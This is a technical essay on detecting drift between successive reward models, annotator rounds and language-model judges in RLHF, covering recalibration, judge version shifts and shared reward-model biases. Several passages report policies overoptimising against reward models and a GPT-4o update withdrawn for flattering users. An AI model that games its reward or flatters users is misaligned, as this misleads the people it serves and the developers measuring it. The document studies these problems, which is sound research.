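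The effects are additive here, but they often won't be. A new rule about tables can't affect old pairs that contain no tables, so the effect of the instructions would depend on the pairs. The developer should then report that effect separately for each kind of pair.

The cost depends mainly on the smallest effect worth detecting. If judgements are independent, detecting an 8-point effect with 80% probability takes about 1,200 judgements across the whole design, and a 3-point effect takes about 8,700. At one to ten dollars per human comparison, that is about $1,200 to $12,000 for an 8-point effect and $8,700 to $87,000 for a 3-point effect. Changing one factor at a time would need only four of the eight combinations but twice as many judgements for the same precision, because each comparison would use data from only two of those four combinations.

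However, judgements by the same person aren't independent. If annotators' individual rates differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between ten returning and ten new annotators has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, no matter how many pairs each person judges. A 3-point difference between the groups would then be weak evidence. Comparing instructions is easier, because the developer can randomly assign people from both groups to each version. One person shouldn't use both versions in quick succession, because someone who has just read the new guideline may keep applying it under the old instructions.

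The design costs very little with an AI judge. The developer can run the old version of the judge with both the old and new instructions, then do the same with the new version. The developer may even be able to afford to relabel the whole training set and train several reward models on each set of labels. If the base network and the pairs are the same, a consistent difference between the two groups of reward models must come from the labels.

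### Recalibration and redefinition

In the example, the returning annotators changed by 2 points although they judged the same pairs under the same instructions. Organisational researchers classify such changes as alpha, beta or gamma change, a distinction that Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager made in 1976. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines the terms for people who fill in the same questionnaire twice. Alpha change is a real change in what people are rating. Beta change is a recalibration of the scale, as when someone rates a behaviour 2 at first and later rates identical behaviour 3. In gamma change, people redefine the attribute itself, for example by changing their idea of what counts as leadership.

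| Change | What happens when annotators rate helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Alpha | The new responses really are more helpful |
| Beta | Annotators now expect more, so a response that earned 4 earns 3 |
| Gamma | Annotators used to take "helpful" to mean informative and now take it to mean supportive |

Alpha change is impossible when annotators rate a stored response again, unless the response has become outdated. Psychologists can't rule it out so easily. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts how George Howard and colleagues coined the term "response shift" in 1979. After a course meant to reduce dogmatism, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, yet said in interviews that the course had helped. The researchers suspected the participants had adopted a stricter standard, and proposed asking people after a course to rate how dogmatic they had been before it,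 so that both ratings would use the later standard. That method relies on memory, whereas an annotator can read the old response again.

Beta change, in which annotators recalibrate how they use the scale, matters mostly for ratings. An annotator who becomes stricter will usually mark both responses in a pair lower, which leaves the choice between them the same. Gamma change, in which annotators come to understand the question differently, can reverse the choice. Pairwise comparisons therefore protect a reward model from much of the beta change between rounds, but not from gamma change.

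To detect beta change, in which a person recalibrates the rating scale, Bedeian and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts each person's later ratings from their earlier ones. They used ratings of an ideal workplace as the fixed reference. Stored responses could serve as the reference for annotators. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean no recalibration. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is −1, the annotator now rates everything one point lower. A weak correlation may mean the person has redefined the attribute.

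Terborg (1982), in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, concluded that this technique can cause serious problems of interpretation. Random error is one difficulty. If an annotator's repeated ratings correlate at 0.8 and have the same spread, the fitted slope will be 0.8 even if nothing has changed. As in trend scoring, the developer needs repeated ratings from within the first round as a baseline.

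Factor models are another way to separate these changes if annotators rate several attributes. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* treats a new pattern of loadings as redefinition, loadings of a different size as a change in priorities, and different intercepts as recalibration. These correspond to failures at the configural, metric and scalar steps. But *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that what looks like a change in priorities may be uneven recalibration, and vice versa. The method also assumes that most people shift in the same direction, because if half the annotators became stricter and half more lenient, the average could stay the same.

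### Labels without a settled preference

All of these methods assume that annotators have a standard that could change, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that sometimes annotators have no such standard. They examined two public datasets with ratings from 0 to 100: PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. When the same person had rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

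Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given inconsistent ratings to an identical prompt and response. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no real opinion. They judged another 32% to be preferences that people constructed on the spot, for instance when a neutral answer about a celebrity could seem either balanced or evasive. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

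In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who introduced a stricter quality filter in the second round could therefore get a harsher reward model even though no annotator had changed their mind. Random inconsistencies, by contrast, would mostly add noise and shrink the unit of reward.

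The consistent annotators may not have been the better judges. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can't give similar prompts ratings 15 points apart, so the scale's upper limit alone could make harsh raters look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Until that is known, the developer should apply the same filter to both rounds before comparing them.

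### Correcting for individual raters

Some differences between annotators are simpler. One person's 60 may be another's 75. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a separate line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward + offset + error

With only a few ratings, a person's line will be unreliable, so the method pulls it towards the average line. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

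weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of this rater's estimate)

Suppose offsets have a variance of 100 across raters, and one rater's estimated offset is 20 points above average. If the error variance of that estimate is 25, the weight is 0.8 and the method uses an offset of 16. If the rater has rated very few items and the error variance is 300, the weight is 0.25 and the offset is 5.

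Among 1,394 raters in PRISM, the correction reduced the typical error in predicting a rating by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3. In PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.66%. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier PRISM ratings and tested them on later ones, the reduction was 7.55%, so raters' habits seem fairly stable over the period of that dataset. The method needed at least five ratings per person to beat the common line, and it made predictions worse for 28% of raters. It could also understate real differences among people from small groups who had rated few responses. In a separate test on coherence ratings, two of four base networks gave much larger errors with the correction than without it.

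Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34% after the correction, because an increasing linear function preserves the order of responses. PEBS can therefore correct for beta change but not for gamma change.

The developer could also use the lines to help identify which annotators have recalibrated, by fitting them with a single reward model to ratings of the same responses in both rounds. If one returning annotator's offset falls by 6 points while the others stay the same, that person has probably become stricter. If the developer used each round's own reward model instead, a general rise in the new model's scores would lower everyone's offset and could be mistaken for stricter rating.

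### When the developer means to change the standard

Bedeian and colleagues point out that an intervention can be intended to produce gamma change. An organisation might train its managers to mean the same thing by "leadership". A new annotation guideline has a similar aim, as when Meta rewrote its annotation questions to suit new features. The developer then expects the labels to change and needs to know whether they changed in the right way.

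What counts as right depends on why the annotators' judgements matter. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In extension, annotators apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. In evidence, they provide information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or a community's views. In authority, they decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

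Suppose second-round annotators prefer shorter answers than the designers do. If their role is extension, they have made a mistake and the designers can overrule them. If they are evidence of what users like, the designers have learned something and should take it into account. If they have authority, the designers have a reason to follow them even while disagreeing. Applied to successive rounds, the roles give different meanings to the same change in the labels:

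| Role of annotators | Correction | Update | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Clearer instructions end a misreading of what the designers want | The designers change their minds | Annotators drift away from what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | Better-qualified annotators find mistakes in old labels | The facts change | Less qualified annotators replace experts |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample replaces a skewed one | The community's views change | The sample becomes skewed |
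| Authority | A fair procedure replaces an unfair one | A representative group decides differently | Designers remove annotators who disagree with them |

The annotators' role also determines which checks make sense. Coyne argues that testing annotators against the designers' own answers suits extension, and that measuring agreement between annotators suits both extension and questions of fact. Neither check suits a poll of community views, where the developer may want to measure disagreement. Low agreement in trend scoring is therefore a fault when the labels concern medication doses, but may reflect real differences of opinion when they concern offensive language.

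Many developers haven't made the annotators' role clear. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened annotators for agreement with them. Yet the instructions asked annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. Annotators who have to guess may guess differently in the next round. Anthropic's researchers, in a 2022 project that Coyne classes as evidence, let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If a developer moved from evidence to extension between rounds, the labels would represent a different standard even if annotators were asked the same question.

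Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, such as extension for style and evidence for factual accuracy. This also helps when comparing rounds, because a deliberate change to the style guideline needn't affect the accuracy labels.

A published model specification or constitution, which sets out how a model should behave, raises the same questions when an AI judge applies it. In Coyne's analysis, the designers' choice of principles is extension, while the judge interprets their wording based on its training data. Revising a principle is thus an update by the designers, whereas replacing the judge can change how an unchanged principle is applied, perhaps unintentionally.

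### What to record

When testing bodies deliberately change how they score, they may stop comparing old results with new ones. NAEP has no figures for agreement across years in its 2008 arts assessment because the scoring procedures had changed. A developer who wants to keep the comparison can have annotators judge a sample of old responses under the new guideline, so that the earlier round also has a result on the new standard.

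A developer can tell these changes apart only if it has kept good records. NAEP updates its documentation after each assessment with the decisions scorers and trainers made, including how they applied the scoring guide to new types of answer. For preference labels, the equivalent record would contain the full instructions and worked examples for each round, rulings on difficult cases, the rules for selecting and removing annotators, and an anonymous identifier for each person. It should also include some repeated judgements from within the round, since they can't be collected later.

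For an intended change, the developer should also write down the annotators' role, the reason for the revision and its expected effects before collecting any labels. Suppose the developer adds a guideline to ignore compliments and predicts that the weight on flattery will fall from 0.25 to about 0.05 while correctness still counts three times as much as brevity. If the weight on flattery falls to 0.06 but correctness now counts only 1.5 times as much as brevity, the guideline probably had its intended effect on flattery, but the developer still needs to explain why correctness lost weight relative to brevity.

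## What do published records of successive reward models and judges show?

Developers have published little about how their successive reward models compare. The most detailed records give accuracies, win rates and average scores. Readers can tell from these figures that something changed between rounds, but rarely whether it was the reward model, the labels or the responses. More is known about language-model judges, because anyone can have two versions of a public model score the same text.

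### Four reward models and four batches of preferences

The fullest record comes from CharacterFlywheel, Meta's social chat system. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models, each on all the preference batches gathered up to a different date in late 2024. They then tested every model on all four batches. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the annotators' preferred response higher. In these pairs, annotators judged the last response in a finished conversation.

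| Latest batch in training | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each model is right on 71.5% to 75.4% of pairs from batches it trained on and 55.5% to 61.9% of pairs from later batches. Guessing would score 50%. In the later batches, the September model is right on only 50.0% to 51.3% of pairs from live chats between annotators and characters.

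At least three explanations fit this pattern. The policy may have begun to write new kinds of responses, the annotators may have changed their standard, or each reward model may have overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training pairs that don't carry over to new ones. Nie and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test pairs out of the training data. If they trained on any of those pairs, the high accuracies partly reflect memorization.

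Two results make overfitting more plausible. Adding the October batch raised accuracy on October pairs from 57.2% to 72.1%, but accuracy on November pairs stayed at about 56%. If responses or standards had shifted gradually, October's labels should have improved accuracy on November's pairs. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues split their data into training and test sets, and the reward models matched single annotators' choices on about 59% to 60% of test pairs, close to the figures for unseen batches. Neither result is conclusive, because the separate experiment used different pairs, and an abrupt change in every batch would look much like overfitting. However, adding the November batch raised accuracy on December pairs from 55.5% to 61.9%, so some of what the models learned carried over.

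Nie and colleagues are more favourable. They infer that their batches are compatible, because accuracy on old batches didn't fall as new ones arrived and accuracy on all the data up to December rose from 65.2% to 74.6%. They credit annotation guidelines that they kept largely unchanged. But the December model also trained on the September batch, and if responses from the two months look different, a large network can learn a separate standard for each.

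The rise in overall accuracy is weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose the four batches are equally large, and every model scores 73% on batches in its training data and 57% on the rest. Overall accuracy then rises from 61% with one batch in the training data to 65%, 69% and 73% with two, three and four, even if training on one batch never improves accuracy on another.

Meta revised its annotation questions over time and later adjusted the guidelines to reduce emojis. These changes may not have affected the comparisons, in which annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. Meta could have checked this by having December's annotators judge September's pairs again under both sets of guidelines.

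The table also doesn't show how often the reward models agree. The September and December models are right on 72.5% and 74.2% of the September pairs. They could disagree on as few as 1.7% of those pairs, if the December model corrects a few of the September model's errors and makes no new ones, or on as many as 53.3%, if they are never wrong on the same pair. Since both models had already scored the pairs, counting the disagreements would have needed no new labels.

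### Close pairs and noisy labels

Accuracy can also fall because the pairs have become harder to judge. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches and held out 1,000 pairs from each for testing. As the policy improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly tied. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one response significantly better, 67.5% where they rated it better, 60.9% where they rated it slightly better, and 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

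Suppose these four kinds of pair make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the first batch, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the last. The same reward model's accuracy would fall from 70% to 62%, even though neither its scores nor the annotators' standard had changed. A developer can check whether the mix of pairs explains a drop by comparing the model's accuracy on the two batches separately at each level of preference.

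Label noise can also hide a change. In the experiment with separate training and test sets, three annotators judged every pair. When Nie and colleagues tested against one annotator's choice, picked at random, training on the new pairs improved accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8% to 71.0%. A developer who tests successive reward models on single labels could conclude that two quite different models perform equally well.

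### A higher win rate and less engagement

Version 12 of CharacterFlywheel shows the risk of relying on a reward model's win rate, the share of prompts on which it scores the new policy's response above the old policy's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50% to 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from testers and specialists. In a week-long experiment with real users, engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people use the system, rose by 0.05%. Engagement depth, the average use among people who used it at all, fell by 2.9%.

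Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. The gap between the two win rates is harder to interpret because they describe it in two ways. Their text refers to two kinds of traffic, which would mean that the policy improved on one kind of prompt and got worse on another. A figure caption refers to reward models trained on each kind of traffic, which would mean that the two reward models ranked the policies differently. Scoring both sets of responses with both reward models would distinguish these cases.

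Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Win rates have an advantage over average rewards because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, or changing the unit, doesn't affect them. But using this limit assumes that a win means the same thing under every new reward model. If one model rewards emojis and the next doesn't, a 60% win rate could reflect more emojis in one round and better conversation in the next. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement rose again, but Meta had also changed the annotation guidelines and the training data, so the limit may not have caused the rise.

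Emojis became much more common in versions 11 and 12, but this does not establish that the reward model had started to favour them. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward their use. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

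Scores that weren't comparable between prompts also caused a practical problem at Meta. Nie and colleagues first looked for difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average reward. But longer conversations received systematically lower scores, and role-play and romantic prompts were over-represented by a factor of four. The team switched to selecting prompts whose responses varied most in score, a measure unaffected by a constant added to all of a prompt's scores.

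### When a developer adds a signal to the reward

A combined reward can change even if every reward model stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

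An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward rises by 0.60 per unit of quality and falls by 0.10 per unit of flattery. A second model, trained on users' ratings, has a score that rises by 0.20 per unit of quality and 0.50 per unit of flattery. If the developer adds the second score with a weight of 0.3, the combined reward rises by 0.66 per unit of quality and 0.05 per unit of flattery. Flattery used to lower the policy's reward and now raises it. The main reward model would pass any invariance test because nobody has retrained it, so the developer needs to test the combined reward that the policy is trained on. OpenAI did not publish scores that would let outsiders run this test on the GPT-4o update.

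Nie and colleagues found a similar bias in their users' ratings. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so a model trained on those ratings learned to favour such pleasantries. Meta kept such models out of reinforcement learning and used their scores only as an extra input when ranking candidate responses for training data.

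### Four simulated rounds with a fixed standard

Wolf and colleagues avoided uncertainty about the annotators by simulating them with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which supplied every preference label in four rounds. Smaller reward models, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, learned from these labels. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. The gold model was also the measure of true quality, so the researchers could see when a policy was overoptimising.

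In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. In the fourth round it stayed positive, and the gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores had narrowed. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, while using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample from all rounds gave lower gold scores. Averaging the successive reward models' scores helped little with the smallest models, but with the larger ones it came close to pooling by the fourth round.

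This simulation can't show what happens when the annotators' standard changes, because the gold model never changes. The narrowing gap means the small reward models became better approximations of one fixed target. The advice to pool labels also depends on a fixed standard, because a first-round label is still correct in the fourth round only if the standard hasn't changed.

To compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two reward models' score distributions, Wolf and colleagues first rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For scores a and a′ from one model and b and b′ from the other, the squared discrepancy is

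MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where E is an average over pairs of scores and k is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for very different ones. If scores from different models are as close to each other, on average, as scores from the same model, the discrepancy is zero.

The MMD can detect differences between score distributions even when their averages match. In every round, it fell at first and then rose as the policy moved far from its starting point, most sharply in the first round. But it compares the two sets of scores without matching them by response. Suppose one model gives three responses scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the other gives the same responses 1, 0 and −1. The two distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero, although the models rank the responses in opposite orders. The MMD can also exceed zero for two models that agree perfectly within every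 prompt, because the rescaling doesn't remove each prompt's constant. A correlation of scores within prompts would avoid both problems.

The published results compare each small reward model with the gold model on responses from that round's own policy. They don't show how closely the fourth reward model agrees with the first on the same responses.

Wolf and colleagues also borrow a mathematical concept, performative stability, to define when a reward model no longer needs retraining. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, collecting preferences on the new responses and retraining produces the same reward model. Repeated rounds converge to such a model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the distribution of responses. The last condition usually fails, because a slightly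 different reward can lead to a very different policy. Neural networks don't have convex losses either. So there is no general reason to expect successive reward models to converge, and a stable reward model could still repeat an error its annotators share.

### Replacing one judge with another

Language-model judges are easier to compare cleanly, because researchers can keep the same responses and human labels and change only the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human judgements. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant gains came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with the next size up, on two of the four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, that change raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. Moving from one MiniMax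 release to the next changed accuracy on comparisons by at most 2.2 percentage points.

Two MiniMax releases may not be interchangeable even if the difference between them isn't significant. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts the comparisons that only one of the two judges got right. If each judge were right on 40 comparisons where the other was wrong, the test would show no difference, yet the judges would give opposite verdicts on 80 of the 419 comparisons, or 19%. Policies trained against the two judges could therefore learn different behaviors.

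Yang and colleagues also show that the software around a judge is part of the instrument. They had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points from the first round to the last. But the software recorded a vote for response A whenever it couldn't read a first-round answer, and didn't store the original answers. Some of the apparent gain from debate may therefore come from unreadable first-round answers.

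Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, come closest to an invariance test. They gave old and new versions of three open judges the same machine-learning research proposals and the same instructions, and fixed the exact weights of each version. They describe a judge's score s for a proposal x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of criteria such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight on each criterion, b for an overall offset, and g for an increasing function that converts the total to a mark. A change in b resembles a change of intercept. A change in the relative weights is construct drift. If g becomes flat, the judge gives nearly every proposal the same mark.

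| Judge | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Rank correlation between versions | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.18 | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, so its higher average is little evidence of leniency. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but its final scores no longer reflected those comments. Rewording the instructions partly restored the spread of scores, and the judge could still distinguish good work from bad on a set of code reviews. A developer therefore needs to test a new judge on its intended task, with the instructions it will be given.

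Some of the turnover in the table would have happened without a new judge, because these judges' scores vary from one run to the next. Zhang and Yang measured this variation by having each version score the proposals twice. Changing the version added 12 percentage points to the turnover in the top 30% for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. By that measure, most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral was variation between runs.

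The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations harsher than the old one on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Zhang and Yang point out that a single severity value can't describe this, and classify it as a change in how the judge orders proposals. The pattern alone doesn't show that, since a judge that used the same criteria but spread its scores more widely would also be harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The rank correlation between versions is better evidence of reordering, because it was lower than the correlation between repeated runs of either version. A linear conversion also accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

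Even that doesn't establish a deliberate or systematic change in criteria. Repeated runs of one judge don't show how much its judgments would vary by chance if it were retrained, and outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model with different seeds. Zhang and Yang also acknowledge that they can't tell which criteria gained or lost weight. To find out, they would need to edit proposals on one criterion at a time.

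Attempts to convert scores show why a good anchor set matters. A line fitted to 24 anchor proposals failed to correct the average difference on other proposals for either Qwen or Gemma. The old Gemma judge had scored the anchors within a narrow range, so the slope could not be estimated reliably. A line fitted to 40 or more randomly chosen proposals removed about three quarters of the average difference for Qwen, but scores for individual proposals still disagreed.

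Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a developer adopts a new judge. It checks first whether the scores have collapsed, then whether the order has changed more than it would between repeated runs, and finally whether a conversion would be enough. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but kept them fixed for two further pairs. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the audit recommended a conversion. The two versions disagreed on 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions for the audit's 48 anchors, which greatly underestimated the 33% disagreement on the larger set. The conversion was still useful, reducing disagreement on the larger set to 19%.

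### A fixed judge whose failure rate changed

A judge's results can also change during training even when the judge stays the same. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to show a person wearing a chosen garment. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each pair of input images and marked each item pass or fail. It failed 11% of items in the first five training steps and 14% in the next fourteen. The failure rate dropped to 3% around step 40, then rose to 15% around step 60 and 19% by the end.

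Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality at different times. But the images had probably deteriorated, because the paper's separate error count, made by the larger GPT-5, also worsened after step 40. The rubrics differed between image pairs as well. In one example, 19 of 37 items were general checks for faults such as blur or duplicated limbs, which every image passed. If an image fails three of the other 18 items, its failure rate is 17% on those items but 8% on the full rubric. A different mix of general and specific items could therefore change the failure rate even if the images and the judge's strictness on each item stayed the same.

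The study also shows that the level of such scores means little unless the judge is fixed. GPT-5 gave the original image model and three retrained versions average rubric scores between 0.81 and 0.88, while Qwen3.6, an open model, gave them between 0.09 and 0.11. Both judges ranked the four in the same order, so a developer would have chosen the same version with either, but a cut-off set for one judge would not work for the other.

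To find out whether GPT-5-mini's verdicts had drifted, the researchers would need to store images and rubrics from steps 40 and 60 and have the judge mark both sets again, several times each and in random order. If the later images still failed more often under comparable rubrics, the images had changed. If the difference disappeared, it came from the judge or the software that called it. Repeating the marking would also reveal any unannounced update by the provider, a risk that Ikezogwo and colleagues acknowledge.

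## What can these tools not detect?

Two reward models can pass every test described so far and still both reward the wrong thing. The tests only compare the models with each other, on responses the developer chose and features the developer measured. They miss a fault if both models share it, if it shifts every indicator at once, if nobody measured it, or if it cancels out on average. Policy training adds a further difficulty because it increases the share of responses that the reward model overrates.

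### Both models can share a fault

Passing the invariance tests doesn't show that either reward model measures the intended construct. Suppose both the old and the new reward model add 0.05 to a response's score for every word above 30. Their loadings, intercepts and weights on length are equal, and one score conversion works for every kind of response. The retrained model measures the same thing as before, but both models partly measure length.

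Reward models often agree with each other more than with people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten public reward models and the users of a website, EloEverything, ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The users' ranking came from 1.8 million choices about which of two items they ranked higher. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users, which means they put roughly 78% and 65% of pairs in the same order, respectively. "Black people" ranked about 200th with users and about 6,600th on average with the reward models. Some disagreement is expected because the users weren't a representative sample and also saw pictures. But a developer who replaced one of these models with another could easily carry over the low ranking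 without noticing.

Fein and colleagues found a shared fault that is easier to judge. They added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers to factual and mathematical questions. All five reward models they tested tended to score wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The five models came from three families of base network, so changing the base network might not have removed the problem.

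The best remedy is to test each reward model against a standard that doesn't come from another reward model. Fein and colleagues use questions with known answers. A correct answer stated directly should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong one and then a wrong one stated directly. Two models that agree perfectly with each other can both fail this test. The test works only where an answer key exists, and a model that passes on school mathematics may still misjudge a letter of condolence.

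### Every indicator can move together

A factor model detects drift by comparing indicators with one another, so it can miss a change that affects them all. Suppose a reward model has heads for correctness, completeness and clarity, with loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The new policy writes more confidently, and the retrained reward model adds 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 to the three scores because of the tone. Because these increases are proportional to the loadings, the analysis finds equal loadings and equal intercepts, and the new policy's responses appear half a unit more helpful. If only the clarity score had risen, the scalar step, which tests for equal intercepts, would have detected the change.

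Both reward models scored the same stored responses, so the developer can still see that the models disagree about how much better the new policy is, but can't tell from the scores which model is right. The new model may overrate a confident tone, or the old one may have underrated responses unlike any in its training data.

Anchors can cause the same problem. In the earlier example of equating through a third judge, one point on the judge's scale was worth 1.6 points on the old reward scale. If the provider had updated the judge between rounds and made it half a point more lenient, every second-round response would have appeared 0.8 points better after conversion.

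A change of base network could plausibly move many scores together. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma models averaged five about relationships, such as "love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. The Llama models averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same preference data and settings, and it was already present in the base networks before preference training. Heads that share a base network would probably share such a bias.

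To separate this kind of drift from real improvement, a developer needs a criterion outside the set of indicators. For example, people could compare old and new responses without knowing which policy wrote which, and a program could check responses with verifiable answers. If the blind comparisons show no improvement, the half-unit gain probably came from the reward model. But these comparisons won't reveal the drift if the confident tone also sways the people making them. And for some differences, such as whether "love" should score above "freedom", no reference answer exists.

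### Features nobody measured

The regression in the flattery example can find a new weight on flattery only because the developer asked people to rate flattery. Editing tests and rubrics are also limited to the features the developer chooses to check. If the retrained model has begun to reward quotations from famous scientists, a test of length, tone and flattery may miss the change.

Some recent methods help propose features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for why a reward model scored one response above another, filters them with counterfactual tests, and groups those that pass. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six possible faults, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data built from these explanations improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks, which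 suggests the method found real weaknesses.

*BiasReducer* (2026) works inside the network, training an encoder to find attributes that the reward model is sensitive to, such as length or confidence, then adjusting the final layer to reduce their influence. For each new dataset, it ranks the attributes by their effect on the scores and corrects only the relevant ones. Averaged across five reward models, one version of the method improved results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

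A developer could run either method on both rounds' reward models and compare the two lists of features. Rare features would often be missing from both lists. A feature present in 1% of pairs has a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50, and one in 0.1% of pairs has a 5% chance. Someone also has to decide whether each feature is a fault. For example, a numerical statement of uncertainty is useful when the number is accurate but misleading when it is only there for show.

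### Averages can hide opposite changes

A loading or regression weight summarizes a neural network linearly, but the network's response to a feature such as flattery can depend on the context. In this invented example, half of the prompts are factual questions and half ask for an opinion.

| Prompts | Old weight on flattery | New weight on flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.05 | −0.15 |
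| Requests for an opinion | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| All prompts together | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The pooled weight hasn't changed, but a policy trained against the new model will learn to flatter people who ask for an opinion.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found something similar when they applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models. The correction estimates how reward varies with length across a dataset and subtracts that pattern from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled all the prompts. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models now gave longer responses lower scores, and for three of them the relation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,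 all five models now gave longer responses higher scores. The relation within prompts affects which response a developer chooses as the best for each prompt. When the researchers chose responses this way on GSM8K, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for one model.

Tests that fit a straight line can also miss a curved relationship when the anchor responses cover only part of the curve. Suppose one reward model adds 0.01 for every extra word, and another gives a reward of −((words − 200)/100)², which peaks at 200 words. On responses spread evenly around 150 words, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.01 for both models. Around 250 words, the slope is still 0.01 for the first model but −0.01 for the second. The models would therefore have equal loadings on an anchor set of short responses, but their rewards would diverge once the policy wrote longer ones.

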